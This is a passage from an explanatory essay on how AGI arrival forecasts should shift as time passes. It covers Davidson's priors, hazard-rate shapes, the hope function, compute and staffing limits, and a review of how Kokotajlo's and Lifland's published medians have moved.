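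He found that the number of virtual successes makes little difference to the chance by 2036. It makes a large difference to the median, though. In continuous time, Una's formula becomes

S(t) = (b ÷ (b + t))^v, where b = v/f

Halving S requires multiplying b + t by 2^(1/v), so the median date moves 2^(1/v) years later for each year that passes without AGI. That is four years with half a virtual success, two years with one, and 1.07 years with ten, which is nearly Carl's case. In the 1/300 case, going from half a virtual success to two raises the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 3.5% to 4.7%, but brings the median from about 640 years away to 275.

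Davidson rejected very small numbers of virtual successes because they make the estimated yearly chance fall implausibly fast. He argued that if someone thought the yearly chance was 1/100, fifty years of failure shouldn't lower it to 1/600, as it would with a tenth of a virtual success. With that value, each year without AGI would also move the median about a thousand years later.

### From 4% to 8%, and what news could do

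A calendar year is a poor measure of effort if research is growing. Davidson also tried counting a trial for each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, and for each 1% increase in the computation used to develop the largest AI system. He expected both quantities to grow quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain many trials. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose to 8% using researcher-years and 15% using computation.

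His overall estimate combined these rules. He gave a starting weight of 30% to each of the three trial definitions and 10% to AGI being impossible, then adjusted the weights to reflect that AGI had not yet arrived. Rules under which this was more likely gained weight relative to the others. If two rules start with equal weights and gave it probabilities of 50% and 25%, the first ends up with two-thirds of their combined weight. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100, so his central forecast has no median before 2100.

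This 8% leaves out almost everything people now argue about when they forecast AGI. Davidson asked what you should believe if you had gone into isolation in 1956 and since then had received only yearly figures for the inputs to AI research and the news that AGI had not arrived. You would know nothing about what AI systems could do. He meant the answer as a starting point to combine with other evidence.

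Epoch AI reports that Davidson thought his own near-term figures were too high because his method ignored how far the AI systems of the time were from AGI. Progress since then has weakened that argument. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast of a 35–65% chance of expert-level AI before 2028 relies on evidence that Davidson deliberately excluded.

A probability of 8% means odds of 8 to 92, so raising it to 50% takes evidence that is 11.5 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own would considerably surprise someone who had been in isolation since 1956, so a factor of that size doesn't seem excessive. But nobody can calculate that factor from the data, and someone who thinks such agents would be almost as likely if AGI were still fifty years away will stay much closer to 8%.

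The chance also depends on how fast inputs grow. For his central estimates, Davidson assumed that spending on computation would rise to $1 billion by 2036 and then stay there. If spending rises faster, his computation rule counts more trials in the same years and gives a higher chance of AGI, even without evidence about what the resulting systems can do.

### A median that disappears

Una and Laplace's rule both assume that AGI will come eventually. Davidson drops that assumption by giving a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. Each year without AGI then makes impossibility more likely, because such a year is certain if AGI is impossible but not if it is possible. The increase can be small, and 64 years without AGI would have raised the 10% to only 12% if the sole alternative were the calendar-year case with a first-trial probability of 1/300. The increase is much larger for someone who expects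 AGI soon.

Ned gives a 20% chance of never. If AGI is coming at all, he thinks, it has a constant hazard of 0.1 a year. His chance of no AGI after t years is

S(t) = 0.2 + 0.8e^(−0.1t)

At the end of 2026 his median is 9.8 years away, close to everyone else's. The table shows how it changes if AGI doesn't arrive and he sees no other news.

| Date | Chance of never | Remaining wait | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
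| End of 2026 | 20% | 9.8 years | October 2036 |
| End of 2031 | 29% | 12.2 years | March 2044 |
| End of 2036 | 40% | 18.3 years | April 2055 |
| End of 2039 | 48% | 31.9 years | November 2071 |
| November 2040 | 50% | None | None |

After 13.9 years without AGI, Ned's probability that AGI will never arrive reaches 50%. From then on he has no median, because he doesn't give AGI an even chance of arriving by any date. In the final years before this point, his median moves later very quickly. At the end of 2039 it is moving by twelve years per year, because the 50% point is far out in the thin tail of his distribution.

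In November 2040 he still gives AGI a 32% chance of arriving within ten years, compared with 51% at the end of 2026, though readers who saw only his dates might think he had lost all confidence in it during 2040. When the chance that AGI never comes is close to one half, a small change in that chance can add decades to the median or leave no median date at all.

### The hope function

Psychologists studied the same reasoning in people looking for lost objects. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and is equally likely to be in any of them. You open the drawers one by one and find nothing. The hope function is the chance that the letter is in the desk after you have found a given number of drawers empty.

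One student found an easy way to calculate the chances. Each drawer starts with a 10% chance of holding the letter, so the 20% chance that the letter is elsewhere can be treated as two extra drawers that can't be opened. After seven drawers turn out to be empty, three of the ten remain, and only one of those is in the desk. The chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 33%, but the chance of finding it in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 33%.

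Most people find this combination difficult. Of 61 students in the main experiment, 12 saw that the first chance falls while the second rises, and none got all the numbers right. Many left one of the two chances unchanged, some because they had learned that past coin flips don't affect later ones and thought the same applied here. A forecaster who made this mistake about AGI would keep her estimate of the chance that it never comes at 20%, however long she waited.

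The chance of finding the letter in the next drawer rises only because the searcher doesn't open the same drawer twice. Falk and her colleagues also considered an absent-minded searcher who forgets which drawers she has tried. After she has failed seven times, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 61%, and the chance that she finds it on the next attempt has fallen to 7.6%. Ned's forecast works like her search, because the yearly chance of AGI, if AGI is possible, doesn't rise as time passes. For someone who thinks researchers are working through a limited list of ideas, the chance of AGI next year can rise even as the chance that AGI ever arrives falls.

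In 2011, commenters in *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* applied the hope function to AI. They started with 90% belief that creating AI is possible and asked how much would be left if it hadn't happened by a certain year. If q is the initial belief and S(t) is the chance of no AI by date t, supposing that AI is possible, the remaining belief is

q × S(t) ÷ (q × S(t) + 1 − q)

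One commenter used normal distributions centred on 2050. Another asked for an exponential distribution, as a more natural model of waiting, and a reply gave one with a mean of 50 years from 2000. The reply also included the model of successive breakthroughs described earlier, with five breakthroughs taking an average of ten years each.

| No AI by | Normal, standard deviation 10 | Normal, standard deviation 17 | Exponential | Five breakthroughs |
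|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 90% | 89% | 83% | 88% |
| 2050 | 82% | 82% | 77% | 80% |
| 2070 | 17% | 52% | 69% | 61% |
| 2099 | 0.03% | 1.7% | 55% | 22% |

All four distributions have a mean of 2050, and until then they give fairly close probabilities that AI will ever arrive. If AI still hasn't arrived by 2070, those probabilities range from 17% to 69%. The narrow normal distribution puts 98% of its probability before 2070, so if AI is possible, it should almost certainly have arrived by then. The exponential puts only 75% there. A forecaster who is more confident about the date therefore has to lower her belief that AI will ever arrive by more if it doesn't come when she expected.

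The two normal columns show how much this depends on the assumed spread. The commenter chose the standard deviation of 17 years to fit a survey whose 10% date was 2028 and whose 50% date was 2050. With that spread, belief is 52% in 2070 instead of 17%. The commenter noted that the fit is only approximate, because the survey's dates already allowed for AI being impossible, while the hope function needs dates that assume it is possible.

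One participant used these calculations to answer the common criticism that earlier AI researchers wrongly predicted AI would arrive in the twentieth century. A missed early date should greatly reduce someone's belief in AI only if they were confident in that date. A person who had spread her belief evenly over the years from 2000 to 2100 would still think AI 47% likely after ninety years without it.

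With a 10% chance that AGI never comes, the median disappears once S(t) has fallen to one-ninth. This happens in 2062 for the narrow normal distribution and around 2110 for the exponential. The forecaster with the normal distribution gets little warning, because at the start of 2060, just over two years before her median disappears, it is still about 2070.

### Medians that assume AGI arrives

A forecaster can avoid a disappearing date by stating a conditional median, the date by which AGI has an even chance of arriving if it arrives at all. Ned's conditional median is always 6.9 years away, so it moves one year later each year, as Carl's does, and it still exists after 2040. But it leaves out his growing doubt that AGI will ever arrive, so he would also need to state the chance that it never does.

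Suppose a survey asks experts how likely AGI is to arrive before 2100 and what their median arrival year is if it does. The median answers are 80% and 2050. The other 20% includes both arrival after 2100 and AGI never arriving.

If a single forecaster holds both of these views, half of her 80% falls by the end of 2050, so her chance of AGI by then is only 40%. She needs another 10 percentage points to reach her unconditional median. If the remaining 40 points are spread evenly up to 2100, her median is in early 2063. If half of them are spread evenly from 2051 to 2060, it is at the end of 2055. Anyone who reports her view as "50% by 2050" therefore puts her median between five and twelve years too early.

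The calculation is not exact for a panel, because the expert in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Take three invented experts:

| | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Median year, given that | Share of that chance falling by 2050 | Chance of AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 80% | 2080 | 10% | 8% |
| Second expert | 95% | 2050 | 50% | 47.5% |
| Third expert | 30% | 2035 | 80% | 24% |
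| Median of the three | 80% | 2050 | 50% | 24% |

This panel would publish the same two figures, 80% and 2050. Multiplying 80% by one half suggests a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, but the members' median estimate of that chance is 24%. The third expert doubts that AGI will come this century but thinks that if it does, it will come early, and the two published medians don't show that the same person holds both views. To find the panel's unconditional median, the survey's organisers would have to combine each expert's own answers before taking the median.

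## Does the chance of AGI stay constant, rise or fall over the years?

Nora, Carl, Rita and Una disagree about how the yearly chance of AGI changes over time, but each of them has assumed an answer without arguing for it. The arguments for each answer depend on what stands between current AI systems and AGI. If researchers lack an idea that could occur to someone at any time, the chance is about the same every year. If AI is improving steadily towards a known level, the chance rises as AI approaches that level. If progress depends on spending that can't keep growing at its present pace, the chance falls once that growth slows.

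### Waiting for an idea

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), its host Dwarkesh Patel argued that language models lack continual learning, the ability to get better at a job by doing it. His human editors improve over months by noticing what works, but a model loses most of what it learned in a session when the session ends. He saw no obvious way to build this ability into existing models. He still gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work, because seven years is a long time in AI. OpenAI had released its first GPT model only seven years earlier.

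This reasoning gives little ground for preferring 2029 to 2031. If nobody knows how to solve a problem, and failed attempts don't reveal how close the solution is, it is reasonable to assume a constant hazard. Suppose the missing idea has an 8% chance of appearing in any year, and developers then need two years to turn it into AGI. The median wait for the idea is 8.3 years, so at the end of 2026 the median for AGI is 10.3 years away, in the spring of 2037. That median moves one year later for every year that passes without the idea. If the idea appears, the remaining wait drops to two years.

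AI companies have strong reasons to release improvements quickly, so Patel thinks people will see a flawed version of continual learning well before a complete one. A forecaster who sees flawed versions get better should raise her estimate of the yearly chance of AGI.

Kokotajlo, replying to the essay, gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to learn on the job as humans do by the end of 2028. He expected AI to be doing much of the coding and research at AI companies by about then, which would speed up the search for new methods. An advance that would likely have come in 2032 at the normal pace could then come in 2028. If he is right, the yearly chance of such an advance depends on how capable AI already is, so it rises as AI improves.

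### The light bulb dispute

A reader of Epoch AI's explainer on Davidson's report objected more generally to Davidson giving every trial the same chance of success. He thought this was absurd because it implies that each failed year leaves the field in the same position as before. He argued that for any particular invention, the earliest attempts had practically no chance, and that the chance rose steeply once inventors had the knowledge and materials they needed.

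Someone else replied that people often invent things by brute force, as Thomas Edison did with the light bulb. Edison tried one filament material after another until carbonised cotton worked, and he would have succeeded earlier if he had tried cotton earlier. They argued that "AI" is likewise only a name for whatever turns out to work, so nobody can identify the right approach beforehand.

The critic answered that Edison's experiments took up a small part of the light bulb's history. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made a light bulb in hundreds of years of trying. Humphry Davy and others were already producing electric light in the early nineteenth century, and inventors had made dozens of working designs before Edison found one that was cheap and durable enough to sell widely.

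The two sides are describing different periods. The yearly chance of success rose enormously over the whole history of the light bulb, but while Edison was working through his list of filaments, each trial was about as likely to succeed as the next. A constant chance therefore suits a forecaster who thinks AI researchers lack only one component, but it poorly describes the seventy years since the Dartmouth workshop.

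Davidson considered versions of his model in which the chance changes over time, and argued that this makes little difference to his results. That may be true of the probability of AGI by 2036, his main concern, but a changing chance does affect how a median moves, because that movement depends on how today's hazard compares with the hazard at the median date.

### Constant per year, or per unit of research?

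Even if each unit of research has the same chance of producing AGI, the chance per calendar year changes with the amount of research done that year. How it changes depends on the unit used to measure research.

Suppose each unit of computation used to develop AI (compute) has the same chance of producing AGI. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year, a 1% chance of AGI in 2027 becomes 2.6% in 2028 and 6.6% in 2029, provided AGI has not already arrived. A participant in *What’s a good probability distribution family*, a LessWrong discussion about which curves to use for AGI timelines, made roughly this assumption. He gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 99% by 2040. His figures work out to compute growth of 46% a year, close to the doubling every two years that Moore's law describes. Another participant objected that he could not know the growth rate so exactly, and that allowing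 for other rates would leave much more than a 1% chance of AGI arriving after 2040.

If each 1% increase in compute has the same chance of success, as in one of Davidson's rules, then the chance that AGI arrives in a given year, if it hasn't already, depends on how fast compute is growing. If 2.6-fold annual growth gives a 10% yearly chance, doubling every year gives 7.4%, and growth of 25% a year gives 2.4%.

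If compute keeps growing but by a smaller percentage each year, the yearly chance of AGI rises assuming it depends on the absolute increase in compute, but falls assuming it depends on the percentage increase. The second assumption seems closer to experience. Ord has described the gains from more compute as steady but dependent on exponentially increasing inputs, which suggests that the percentage increase matters more.

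### A trend that approaches a threshold

A forecaster who thinks progress is measurable can extrapolate it instead of assuming a constant yearly chance of AGI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from METR's measurements of AI agents' time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) they can complete with a given reliability. The forecasters choose the horizon at which they think AI could do all the coding at an AI company, then extend the trend to that point to get a date. They then adjust for possible changes in the trend. The date would be later if growth in compute or staff slows, and earlier if AI speeds up AI research or each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

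If the trend and the threshold were both certain, the hazard would be zero until the date when they meet. Uncertainty about either one spreads the probability over the surrounding years. Kokotajlo, for instance, was unsure whether a horizon of one month would be enough or AI would need one of 100 years. The second is 1,200 times the first, or about ten doublings, which would take only 3.4 years at the recent pace he cited of four months per doubling. As long as exponential growth continues, even large uncertainty about the threshold moves the date by only a few years. This produces a fairly narrow curve like Nora's, with a hazard that rises as the expected date approaches.

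Uncertainty about the trend itself has a much larger effect. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one parameter of the AI Futures model, which controls whether doublings get easier, can move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Replacing accelerating growth with ordinary exponential growth delayed Kokotajlo's date for automated coding by five years, to 2034. The AI Futures Project uses the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long as it has lasted so far. Its forecasters say they wouldn't confidently extend this trend for thirty years, although their simulations run into the 2050s and beyond.

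Suppose AGI needs twelve more doublings of the time horizon. They would take four years at four months each, twelve years at one year each, and thirty-six years at three years each. Compared with one-year doublings, a pace three times faster takes eight years off the wait, but a pace three times slower adds twenty-four. If a forecaster thinks the two are equally likely, her forecast will therefore have a long right tail. If AGI hasn't come by the time a fast trend would have produced it, she has to conclude that the trend is probably slow, and the chance she gives AGI each year may start to fall.

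Thomas Kwa built the simpler model partly in response to this sensitivity. He assumes that the share of AI research that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute (the amount of compute multiplied by software efficiency) grows. His model doesn't use time horizons, and it has 8 parameters instead of 33. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research is in 2032, and most of the simulated runs he shows reach that level by the early to mid-2030s.

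That range is much narrower than most forecasters give for AGI. Kwa acknowledges that his parameters are educated guesses, that he spent about 15 hours on the model, and that he probably can't test it on past data because AI did little AI research before 2025. The range shows how much the date varies if the model is right, but leaves out the chance that the model is wrong, for example because the last 1% of AI research is much harder to automate than the rest. Lifland allowed for this kind of uncertainty when he used the AI Futures model. With his parameters, it gave a median of late 2030 and a 90% date of 2062 for automated coding. He moved his own dates to mid-2032 and 2085, mainly because of possible mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.

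### What happens when compute and staff stop growing so fast?

Patel thinks the yearly chance of AGI will fall sharply after 2030. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he noted that the compute used to train the most advanced systems had been growing more than fourfold a year. He thought this couldn't continue beyond the decade because it would require too many chips, too much electricity and too large a share of the world economy. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easier ones.

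Benjamin Todd of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours put figures on these limits in 2025. He expected AI companies to be able to pay for training runs of about $10 billion by 2028. Another tenfold increase would require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and one more after that would require trillions. AI chips were on course to use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need 40%. OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and the supply of researchers is too limited for the field to keep expanding at that rate for long. Todd expected growth to slow at some point between 2028 and 2032.

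A slowdown of this kind would make progress take much longer. If an advance requires multiplying compute by a certain amount, it takes 2.7 times as long when compute grows by 50% a year as when it triples each year. Five years of progress at the faster rate would take more than thirteen at the slower one.

Ord expects some slowing even sooner. *How well does RL scale?* (Ord, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, improves language models surprisingly little for the compute it uses. Most of the benefit comes from letting models reason at greater length, which makes every use more expensive. Ord also thought that compute for pre-training, the earlier stage of learning from large amounts of text, had stopped increasing. He later said he expected an appreciable slowdown from 2027 rather than in 2026, so rapid progress in 2026 would not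 count strongly against his view.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes part of this. The cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly, so a model that is expensive to run at first may soon be affordable. Epoch AI also thinks the data on how reinforcement learning scales is limited. These are good reasons to doubt that high running costs will hold AI back for long, but the limits on chips, electricity and money that concern Patel and Todd remain.

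A more serious objection is that AI might reach the threshold before the slowdown matters, or might replace the researchers whose numbers can no longer grow. METR's simpler model already includes a slowdown. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then more and more slowly, while the number of human researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by only 10% a year. The median for 99% automation is still 2032, because AI is doing so much of the work by then. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless someone deliberately slows AI down or progress stalls, by which he means that growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better design for AI systems, and companies find no new way to turn spending into better performance.

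Todd described the same question as a race to improve AI's abilities before money and researchers run out. He gave roughly even odds that AI would have transformative effects by around 2030, though his estimate varied between 30% and 80% from day to day. Someone who accepts this view should expect the yearly chance of AGI to be high for several years and low afterwards.

Faye is an invented forecaster who thinks this way. At the end of 2026, she gives AGI a 9% yearly chance until the end of 2031, 4.3% for the following five years and 3% after that. Her median is the end of 2036, the same as Carl's and Una's. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2031, her median moves to the middle of 2052, while Carl's would be 2041 and Nora's 2037. Faye's median would have moved by more than fifteen years in five, although everything had gone as she expected in a world without early AGI.

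### Choosing a curve

Patel called AGI timelines "very lognormal". In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, so the wait is as likely to be more than three times the median as less than a third of it. This distribution arises naturally when the wait is a product of many uncertain factors, as in the example of the twelve doublings. The hazard starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls towards zero.

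Participants in the LessWrong discussion suggested several other families of distributions. The gamma distribution, which AI Impacts used for its 2022 survey of AI researchers, includes the constant hazard and the model of successive breakthroughs described earlier, in which the hazard rises and then levels off. Other gamma curves have a hazard that falls from the start and then levels off. No single gamma curve has a hazard that rises and then falls, as Patel's does, so fitting one to an expert's forecast rules out that shape whatever the forecast is. An average of many experts' gamma curves can have this shape, because experts who expect AGI soon account for most of the early probability and those who expect it late account for most of the later probability.

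One participant considered the log-normal a good first guess but thought it gave too little probability to very early and very late dates. He suggested the log-logistic distribution, which has a similar shape but heavier tails. Another participant recommended a mixture of several log-normals. The first also guessed that even the best possible forecast, built from detailed evidence about hardware, economics and algorithms, would score only one or two bits better than a simple curve, meaning it would give two to four times as much probability to what actually happens. If he is right, the choice of distribution family matters less than whether the family allows the shape the forecaster believes in.

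### The shapes of three published forecasts

Forecasters seldom publish a hazard rate, which is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived before then, but their 10%, 50% and 90% dates show roughly how it changes. If the hazard is constant, the wait to the 10% date is 0.15 times the wait to the median, and the wait to the 90% date is 3.3 times the wait to the median. A forecaster with a median ten years away would then have a 10% date one and a half years away and a 90% date 33 years away. If the first ratio is above 0.15, the hazard is lower, on average, before the 10% date than between that date and the median. If the second ratio is above 3.3, the hazard is lower, on average, between the median and the 90% date than before the median.

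Three published forecasts give enough dates for this comparison. Ord's 2026 forecast is for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038 and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. In December 2025, Lifland gave automated coding a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. The third is Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast for expert-level AI, described at the start.

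| Forecast | Wait to 10% date, divided by median wait | Wait to 90% date, divided by median wait |
|---|---|---|
| Nora (normal) | 0.41 | 1.6 |
| Rita (rising hazard) | 0.39 | 1.8 |
| Carl (constant hazard) | 0.15 | 3.3 |
| Una (unknown rate) | 0.11 | 9 |
| Ord | 0.25 | 8.3 |
| Lifland | 0.23 | 9.1 |
| Kokotajlo | 0.2 to 0.4 | about 5 or more |

For all three real forecasters, the hazard (the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already) rises and then falls. Ord gives AGI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. Combined with his other dates, this implies an average hazard of 3.5% a year for the first three years, 5.7% for the next two, 6.5% from then until 2038, and 1.8% for the rest of the hundred years.

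A log-normal curve doesn't fit Ord's numbers. On such a curve, the ratio of the median wait to the 10% wait equals the ratio of the 90% wait to the median wait. In Ord's forecast, the first ratio is four and the second is more than eight. The second ratio is also larger in Lifland's forecast. Both forecasts look more like a mixture of two views, one in which present methods lead to AGI within a couple of decades and one in which they don't.

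If AGI hasn't arrived by 2038, Ord's median remaining wait will be much longer than the twelve years he started with. It will be about 38 years if his yearly chance of AGI stays at 1.8% from then on. If the chance instead follows a log-logistic curve through his median and 90% dates, falling gradually after 2038, the wait will be about 23 years.

Ord's breakdown of Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term shows the same rise and fall in more detail. The last two columns are calculated from his figures.

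| Period | Chance of arrival, as of January 2026 | Chance of arrival, given none before | Average yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| To January 2029 | 28% | 28% | 10% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 49% | 15% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 35% | 10% |
| After January 2037, or never | 24% | | At most about 6% until 2050 |

Kokotajlo's median in January 2026 was December 2030. Suppose expert-level AI hasn't arrived by January 2029 and he has seen no other news. Of his original probability, 72 percentage points remain, so his new median is the date by which half of that, 36 points, is used up. He gave 35 points to the presidential term that starts that month, so the new median falls just after the term ends, in early 2033. Over three years, his median would have moved later by a little over two years, and his remaining wait would have fallen from 4.9 years to about 4.3.

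Suppose AGI hasn't arrived by January 2033 either. He has 37 percentage points of probability left, and half of that is 18.5. Only 13 points fall in the term from 2033 to 2037, so his median must be later than January 2037. His 90% date was after 2050, so if the yearly chance is constant after 2037, the median is around 2041. His remaining wait would have almost doubled to eight years. A consistent forecaster with his distribution would therefore move the median fairly slowly at first and quickly later.

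### Which shapes are defensible?

The strongest case is for a hazard that rises and then falls, at least in a forecast meant to cover every possibility. It should rise for some years because AI systems are improving and beginning to contribute to AI research. It should eventually fall because compute and staff can't keep growing at recent rates, and because every year without AGI makes it more likely that AGI is harder than the forecaster thought. That last reason applies even if the limits on compute are looser than Patel expects.

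A bell curve like Nora's is defensible for a narrower question, such as when AI will reach a certain time horizon if the trend continues. It is too narrow as a forecast of AGI, because it leaves almost no probability that the trend stops early or that the threshold chosen for AGI is wrong. Carl's constant hazard is a fair approximation over a few years for someone who thinks AGI needs one unpredictable idea. To use it over decades, Carl would have to be sure that the idea isn't getting easier to find and that the yearly chance is 6.7%.

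How long AGI takes to arrive will be a poor guide to which shape was right. The chance of no AGI by the end of 2031 is 86% for Nora, 84% for Rita, 71% for Carl and 62% for Faye, so five years without AGI would favour Nora over Faye by a factor of only 1.4. By the end of 2046 the chances fall to 2.3%, 6.3%, 25% and 37%, so twenty years without AGI would favour Faye over Nora by a factor of about 16, but the answer would be of little use to a government that had waited that long for it.

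Evidence about the causes could arrive much sooner. If growth in compute slows around 2030 and AI progress slows with it, Faye's low yearly chance for the following years will look right. If progress continues at the same pace because AI is doing most of the research, there will be much less reason to expect the chance to fall. Revenue is an early sign of which will happen, since it pays for the next round of compute. In December 2025 Kokotajlo said he would treat AI revenue growing fourfold or more during 2026 as evidence for earlier dates, and growing twofold or less as evidence for later ones.

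Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) propose two more specific signs in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted under human direction. They say planners who assume AGI is far off should reconsider when AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or when it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Either sign would suggest that the chance is still rising, but would not show how close the threshold is, because the remaining work might be the hardest part.

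The time-horizon trend may become less useful as evidence just when it matters most. Longer tasks cost more to test because people have to be paid to complete them for comparison. Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027, leaving forecasters unable to tell steady exponential growth from the acceleration he thinks could come shortly before full automation. He would prefer regular studies of how much AI speeds up programmers, which would measure its contribution to AI research more directly.

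## Have published AGI forecasts moved as a consistent forecaster's would?

A consistent forecaster's median moves because of drift, the effect of time passing without AGI, and because of news. If her median moves two years later during a year without AGI, and time alone would have moved it by one, the other year must be her response to discouraging evidence. If it stays at the same date as years pass, encouraging evidence must have shortened her forecast enough to offset the drift.

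Forecasters don't publish how far their median date should drift as time passes without AGI, and readers can work it out only if they know a good deal of the forecaster's distribution. When they don't, a convenient benchmark is the drift under a constant hazard, which is one year per year. That is too large for a forecaster who expects the hazard to rise and too small for one who expects it to fall.

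A third reason real forecasters revise their dates is that they find a mistake in their reasoning or hear a better argument. An ideally consistent forecaster would never need to revise for this reason. A list of dates doesn't show whether a revision came from better reasoning or from news, so the reasons forecasters give matter as much as the dates.

### Two forecasters' records

The AI Futures Project has published a history of Daniel Kokotajlo's AGI medians since 2018 and Eli Lifland's since 2021. Where either man gave only a year, the group assumed the middle of that year, and the calculations below do the same. The April 2026 dates follow from a later post, in which the group reported that both men's medians for expert-level AI had moved earlier by about a year and a half since January.

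| Forecaster | Period | Median at the start | Median at the end | Movement per year elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | August 2021 to December 2022 | 2029 | 2027 | 1.5 years earlier |
| Kokotajlo | December 2022 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2027 | None |
| Kokotajlo | January 2025 to January 2026 | 2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 years later |
| Kokotajlo | January to April 2026 | December 2030 | Mid-2029 | 6 years earlier |
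| Lifland | July 2022 to April 2025 | 2050 | 2031 | 7 years earlier |
| Lifland | April 2025 to January 2026 | 2031 | January 2035 | 4.7 years later |
| Lifland | January to April 2026 | January 2035 | Mid-2033 | 6 years earlier |

Kokotajlo's record before August 2021 is too rough to include. From his chances of AGI by 2040, the group inferred a median of about 2070 for 2018, when the chance was 30%, and about 2050 for early 2020, when it was 40%. Assuming a constant yearly chance of AGI would give medians of 2061 and 2047. In November 2020 he gave a 50% chance by 2030, but that was for the "point of no return", which need not come at the same time as AGI.

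Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 between December 2022 and January 2025, so his remaining wait fell from about 4.5 years to 2.5. If each forecast assumed a constant hazard, his yearly chance of AGI must have risen from about 14% to 25%. To justify that rise, he would have needed enough encouraging news to shorten the wait by two years.

But a constant hazard is probably the wrong assumption for him. If he expected the hazard to rise in proportion to time, as Rita does, those two years would have moved his median by only five and a half months. A shift that small can go unnoticed when someone states only a year, because spring 2027 and autumn 2027 are both "2027". Looking back at his early 2022 views, he wrote that things had gone mostly as he expected. This sounds more like a forecaster whose yearly chance was rising as he expected than one who kept being surprised.

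During 2025 his date moved later by 3.5 years, which is more than drift can explain. His most likely year was still 2027, so his yearly chance was still rising and the passage of time alone should have moved his date by less than a year. In February he moved from 2027 to 2028, mainly because an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had convinced him. They started from AI's progress on benchmarks and estimated how long the remaining gaps to real work would take to close. He suspected that he found the argument convincing because events such as the slowdown in pre-training had already changed his intuitions. By August his date was the end of 2029, and in November he said "around 2030", because progress seemed somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*.

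The slow pre-training and the comparison with *AI 2027* are new evidence about the world, while the benchmark argument is a better way of thinking about evidence he already had. The same goes for the group's new model of December 2025, which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did. The AI Futures Project attributed the change largely to expecting AI to speed up AI research less before coding is fully automated.

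Lifland's first median was much later, and it moved much further. In 2021 he was close to a published estimate of 50% by 2060, and he discounted shorter timelines because he thought people who held them were more likely to go into AI work. In July 2022 he moved to about 2050 after new evidence showed that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH (mathematics) and MMLU (general knowledge). His later reasons are more mixed. He moved to 2038 by January 2024, probably because of faster progress such as GPT-4, and to 2035 by the middle of that year, at least partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. He says he has forgotten exactly why he made either change. He then moved to 2032 after seeing higher scores than he expected on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, and early results from the group's own model.

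He went back to 2033 in July 2025 after corrections to the model and evidence of "downlift", meaning that AI tools could slow programmers down. In November he moved to 2035 because of results from the next model.

The April 2026 revisions rest more clearly on events. METR's newer measurements showed time horizons growing faster, and new models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The model Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought full coding automation would require from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. The group also noted that annualised revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

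In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become slightly shorter. But a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog had noticed that Kokotajlo's most likely year for expert-level AI had moved from 2027 to 2028, and that the probability he gave to its arrival by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%. The passage of time without expert-level AI could by itself explain this fall, if he had originally given it about a 2.6% chance of arriving between the two forecasts.

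### The choice of window

A critic can get almost any verdict from these records by choosing which dates to compare. From December 2022 to January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved 3.5 years later in 3.1 years, much as Carl's would have. His remaining wait was 4.5 years at the start, fell to 2.5, and was 4.9 at the end. From August 2021 to January 2026, his median moved later by only a third of a year per year, which looks like Rita's pattern. From August 2021 to April 2026, it did not move on net, since it was 2029 on both dates. By the constant-hazard standard, he saw nearly five years' worth of encouraging news on balance over that last period.

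Lifland's record is even more sensitive to the start date. His median moved earlier by 1.75 years per year over the two years to January 2026, but later by 2.3 years per year when measured from December 2024.

Rates calculated over short windows are also a poor basis for extrapolation. "Six years earlier per year" describes a single revision that moved the date eighteen months earlier and happened to come three months after the previous one.

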